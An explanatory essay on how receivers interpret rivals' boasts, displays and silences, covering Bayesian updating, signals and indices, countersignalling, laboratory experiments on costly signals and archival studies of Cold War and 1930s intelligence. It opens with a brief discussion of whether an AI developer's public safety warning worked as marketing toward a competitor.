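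Ding uses the episode to illustrate a warning with two audiences. The marketing remark shows that a competitor may treat a safety warning as an advertisement for the model, but it doesn't show that OpenAI sped up its research. It isn't publicly known whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule, and the access programme had existed since February. Speeding up in Ding's model also means rushing a more capable AI system, which is different from giving defenders more access.

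The announcement also differed from the theoretical model because Anthropic published a summary of the AI model's test results along with the warning. OpenAI could therefore learn about its rival's progress directly instead of inferring it from the danger. Anthropic left the details of unpatched flaws out of the announcement and sent them through coordinated disclosure, which protected software users but didn't hide Anthropic's lead.

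If the remark about marketing was fair, publicity was part of Anthropic's reward for giving the warning. Ding's proof that voluntary warnings reduce risk would then not apply to it, although the warning might still have prevented more harm than it caused.

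## Reading a rival's claims and silences

A receiver can interpret a boast, a display or a silence in three steps:

1. List the types of sender that could have behaved this way, including weak ones that bluff and strong ones that hide.
2. Work out what each type would gain and pay by doing it, and estimate from this how often each would do it.
3. Update the prior belief with Bayes' rule.

Suppose the receiver thinks there is a 20% chance that the sender is strong, and is waiting to see whether it will parade its missiles. Strong senders have missiles to show, so the receiver expects 90% of them to hold a parade. A weak sender would have to use dummies. It would gain 10 if nobody noticed and lose 30 if somebody did, so bluffing is worthwhile only if the chance of exposure is below 25%. The receiver guesses that the chance is that low for 30% of weak senders.

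The table shows what 1,000 such senders would do, and what would change if half of the strong senders that would have held a parade hid their missiles instead:

| | Strong senders | Weak senders | Chance that the sender is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parade | 180 | 240 | 43% |
| Silence | 20 | 560 | 3% |
| Parade, if half hide | 90 | 240 | 27% |
| Silence, if half hide | 110 | 560 | 16% |

A parade more than doubles the receiver's estimate of the probability that the sender is strong, although the sender is still more likely to be weak. When some strong senders hide, silence becomes more worrying, and a parade becomes weaker evidence of strength because a larger share of parades are bluffs. If two-thirds of those 180 strong senders hid, strong and weak senders would be equally likely to hold a parade, and the receiver would learn nothing from seeing one or not seeing one.

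The receiver should check how much its estimate depends on its guess about how often weak senders bluff. With no hiding, a parade raises the estimated chance that the sender is strong to 60% if 15% of weak senders bluff, but to only 27% if 60% of them do. The same increase in bluffing changes the estimate after silence much less, from 3% to 6%.

These rates also depend on what the receiver plans to do. Suppose it will arm against any sender it thinks is more than 10% likely to be strong. At first it ignores silent senders, which gives strong ones a reason to hide. But once about 42 of the 180 are hiding, the estimated chance that a silent sender is strong reaches 10%, and any further hiding would lead the receiver to arm. So the receiver has to repeat the second step after deciding how it will respond.

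### Signals and indices

In his 1970 book *The Logic of Images in International Relations*, the political scientist Robert Jervis divided the evidence about a state into signals and indices. A signal, such as a threat to invade, has an intended meaning that both sides understand, but a dishonest state can send it as easily as an honest one. An index, such as the fuel dumps an army needs before it can invade, is evidence that observers believe is hard to manipulate because it is tied to the state's real strength or intentions.

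Whether something counts as an index depends on the observer's theory of how the world works. In Yarhi-Milo's example, an official who thinks governments start wars to distract their people will take social unrest in a rival state as a sign of coming aggression, while a colleague who rejects that theory will ignore it.

An index loses value when the sender finds out that someone is watching it. Suppose 90% of strong senders and 10% of weak ones have large fuel dumps. With the same 20% prior, seeing the dumps raises the receiver's estimate that the sender is strong to 69%. If a third of the other weak senders learn this and build fake dumps, seeing dumps raises the estimate only to 36%. The Soviet Union exploited an index this way in 1955, when it flew the same bombers past foreign observers several times. A receiver therefore has reason to keep secret how it caught a bluff, because later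 bluffers would otherwise know what to fake.

### When the strongest don't bother to display

Some strong senders stay silent even though they don't want to seem weak. Feltovich, Harbaugh and To (2002) call this countersignalling in *Too cool for school?*. A middling sender displays its strength to show that it is not weak. The strongest sender can rely on other evidence to show this, so it stays silent to distinguish itself from middling senders.

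Their example is a job applicant who must decide whether to mention her good grades. Applicants are worth 400, 700 or 900 to the employer, and the best and worst are equally common. Only the worst have bad grades, and lying about grades is too risky. The employer will also get a reference from each applicant's former boss. It will be good for the best applicants, bad for the worst, and equally likely to be good or bad for the middling ones.

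Suppose the employer expects only middling applicants to mention their grades. A middling applicant who does so earns 700. If she kept quiet, she would earn 900 with a good reference and 400 with a bad one, an average of 650. A top applicant earns 900 by keeping quiet but only 700 by mentioning her grades. So everyone does what the employer expects.

If the reference is wrong about a quarter of the best and worst applicants, the best still average 712.5 by keeping quiet. Mentioning their grades would be better for them only if the reference was wrong more than about 28% of the time.

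A receiver that suspects countersignalling should interpret silence alongside its other information. If an applicant says nothing, a good reference suggests that the applicant is among the best, and a bad one suggests that the applicant is among the worst. For a government, reports from spies or satellites could serve as the reference. Countersignalling also differs from feigning weakness in this respect, since a sender that feigns weakness would not want the receiver to see those reports.

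Feltovich and colleagues tested the idea in 1995, mostly with undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh. In each round, 16 players drew a high, medium or low skill level and chose a good or bad grade. A good grade cost low-skilled players 350 and medium-skilled players 25, but gave high-skilled players a bonus of 25. Players also received a test result. A computer then paid them the average worth of everyone with the same grade and result.

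In half of the sessions, every player had an even chance of passing the test, so it revealed nothing. In the others, high-skilled players always passed, low-skilled ones always failed, and medium-skilled ones passed half the time. High-skilled players should then have chosen bad grades, even though this meant giving up the bonus. Nearly all of them began with good grades in both kinds of session. The table shows the share of players who chose good grades in the last three rounds, with the theory's prediction in brackets:

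| Skill level | Test reveals nothing | Test reveals skill |
|---|---|---|
| High | 95% (100%) | 56% (0%) |
| Medium | 95% (100%) | 75% (100%) |
| Low | 23% (0%) | 4% (0%) |

Only about half of the high-skilled players had learned to countersignal by the end. Learning may have been slow because the first players to try it often ended up worse off. If the other high-skilled players were still choosing good grades, switching was worthwhile only when at least seven of the eight medium-skilled players had good grades too, which happened in 18 of 48 rounds. Because a computer played the employer, the experiment can't show whether human receivers would recognise a countersignal.

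### Do receivers notice who can afford a signal?

*Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Quek, 2016) reports three controlled experiments in which resolute senders were more likely to sink costs, but receivers did not give way as the senders expected. Quek's doctoral thesis, *Rationalist Causes of War* (2013), describes three experiments of this kind in detail.

Two of them used a game in which a sender threatens to fight unless the receiver stays out of a dispute. Half of the senders are resolute and will fight, and the rest are bluffing. The threat is either free or costs the sender 2. A bluffer gets 3 if the receiver stays out and 2 otherwise, so it always does worse by making the costly threat. A resolute sender gets 10 if the receiver stays out and 4 if it doesn't. The receiver gets 6 by staying out, 10 by confronting a bluffer and 2 by confronting a resolute sender. It should stay out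 after a costly threat, because only a resolute sender can gain from making one.

Quek ran the game online with 339 American adults and in a laboratory with 64 students at MIT:

| | Online | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Resolute senders who paid | 30% | 49% |
| Bluffers who paid | 11% | 10% |
| Receivers who stayed out after a costly threat | 55% | 71% |
| Receivers who stayed out after a free threat | 51% | 56% |

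Neither difference between receivers was statistically significant, though the laboratory difference could be real but too small to confirm with 96 decisions. When asked afterwards, the students also rated costly threats as more credible, but the online receivers did not.

Ignoring the cost was a mistake even though some bluffers paid it. The online receivers faced threats from an earlier group of senders, in which 9 of 15 resolute senders and 3 of 15 bluffers had paid. Resolute senders therefore made 75% of the costly threats and 33% of the free ones. Confronting the sender was worth 4 on average after a costly threat and 7.3 after a free one, while staying out was always worth 6. The receivers didn't know these rates, but they had seen the payoffs and could have worked out that bluffers had no reason to pay.

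Another 117 online receivers did not know the senders' payoffs, so they could not work this out. Yet 62% of them stayed out after a costly threat and 45% after a free one. That difference may be due to chance, but it suggests the better-informed receivers made little use of what they knew.

Given how the online receivers behaved, a resolute sender averaged 5.3 by paying to make the threat and 7.1 by making it for free. A resolute sender that expects receivers to ignore the cost will make the threat for free, so a receiver shouldn't take a free threat as proof of a bluff.

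In the third experiment, 210 American adults read about a country that had mobilised its army over a disputed territory. They found its threat no more credible when the mobilisation was "very costly" than when it was "not very costly". In a larger version with 425 people, participants doubted the threat more when the war itself would be expensive.

These results do not show that receivers always ignore costs. The online players could win a bonus of at most a dollar, and a cost of 2 may have been too small to impress them. In later experiments, Quek found that the credibility of a sunk cost rises with its size along an S-shaped curve, barely at first and then steeply. The pattern also appeared in China. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon surveyed members of Israel's parliament for *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (2018) and found that both sunk costs and tied hands made a state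 seem more resolute. The signals' effect depended on the members' general outlook on foreign policy, but not on their military or political experience.

Governments may rarely have to interpret a pure sunk-cost signal. Altman and Quek (2024) looked for real cases and found almost none. They argue that states prefer to spend the money on something that would also help them in a war.

### What leaders and intelligence services look at

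Yarhi-Milo used archives to test whether governments infer a rival's intentions from its costly actions, such as invading a country or signing an arms control treaty, or from changes in its armed forces. Her cases are British views of Nazi Germany, and American views of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and Ronald Reagan's second term. In each, she checked whether officials changed their minds when the evidence changed, and whether they gave that evidence as their reason.

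Costly actions changed some policymakers' minds but not others'. Germany's occupation of Czechoslovakia in March 1939 convinced Neville Chamberlain that he could not rely on Nazi assurances, and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan transformed Jimmy Carter's view of the Soviet Union. But Carter's secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, continued to see the Soviet Union as merely opportunistic. Ronald Reagan's defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, believed throughout his time in office that it was expansionist, despite Mikhail Gorbachev's costly concessions.

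Disagreement alone doesn't prove that anyone reasoned badly. If hostile states take an action three times as often as peaceful ones, seeing it should raise one observer's suspicion of hostility from 20% to 43% and another's from 60% to 82%. Weinberger's refusal to change his view at all is harder to defend, because it would make sense only if a hostile Soviet Union had been just as likely as a peaceful one to make the same concessions.

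Reagan did change his mind, and his private meetings with Gorbachev were a large part of the reason. Chamberlain and his colleagues also paid attention to Hitler's tone and mood. Intelligence services relied more on counts of weapons, and their heads could find it hard to argue with a leader who had met the other side. Stansfield Turner, who ran the CIA under Carter, said he had to allow that Carter might understand the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev better because Carter had met him.

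Yarhi-Milo does not try to establish whose assessments were correct, so her study can't show that vivid impressions are worse evidence than weapons. All the observers she studied worked for Western democracies. In Britain, the Foreign Office was responsible for political intelligence, which partly explains why the military chiefs concentrated on German arms.

### Errors at each step

If a receiver leaves a possible type of rival off its list, later evidence cannot add it, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero. Britain's military chiefs estimated in April 1938 that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942, and assumed it would wait until it was ready. They had neglected the possibility that a hostile government would be willing to fight early, and war came in September 1939. In 1950, American officials similarly gave too little weight to the possibility that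 China was strong and hiding its strength.

Errors in the second step often come from looking at how much a sender gave up to send a message instead of asking which types would have been willing to give that up. Bradley (2024), in *Real-effort and Communication*, found that people trusted promises more often when the promises took more effort to send, although the senders were not significantly more trustworthy. Receivers may also judge friendly and hostile acts by different standards. *Quick on the Draw* reports a survey experiment in which Americans took the mobilisation of a small part of an army as a sign of aggression but did not see the withdrawal of even a large part as conciliatory. This asymmetry makes some sense because a hostile state gains by looking peaceful, but a frightened state may also mobilise. The laboratory receivers who trusted silence too much made the simpler mistake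 of not asking who would want to stay silent.

The receiver can check the third step, because the possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the prior. In the first parade example, the estimate has a 42% chance of rising to 43% and a 58% chance of falling to 3%, which averages 20%. So if a parade would make the receiver more suspicious, the lack of one must make it less suspicious. American analysts broke this rule when they failed to find the Soviet bombers they expected and then assumed that the Soviet Union must be building missiles instead.

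Another error in updating is to count the same evidence twice. Yarhi-Milo found that American intelligence analysts forecast Soviet forces partly by assuming certain Soviet intentions, and then inferred those intentions from the forecasts. A receiver that counted one parade twice, perhaps because two agencies had reported it separately, would put the chance that the sender was strong at 69% instead of 43%.
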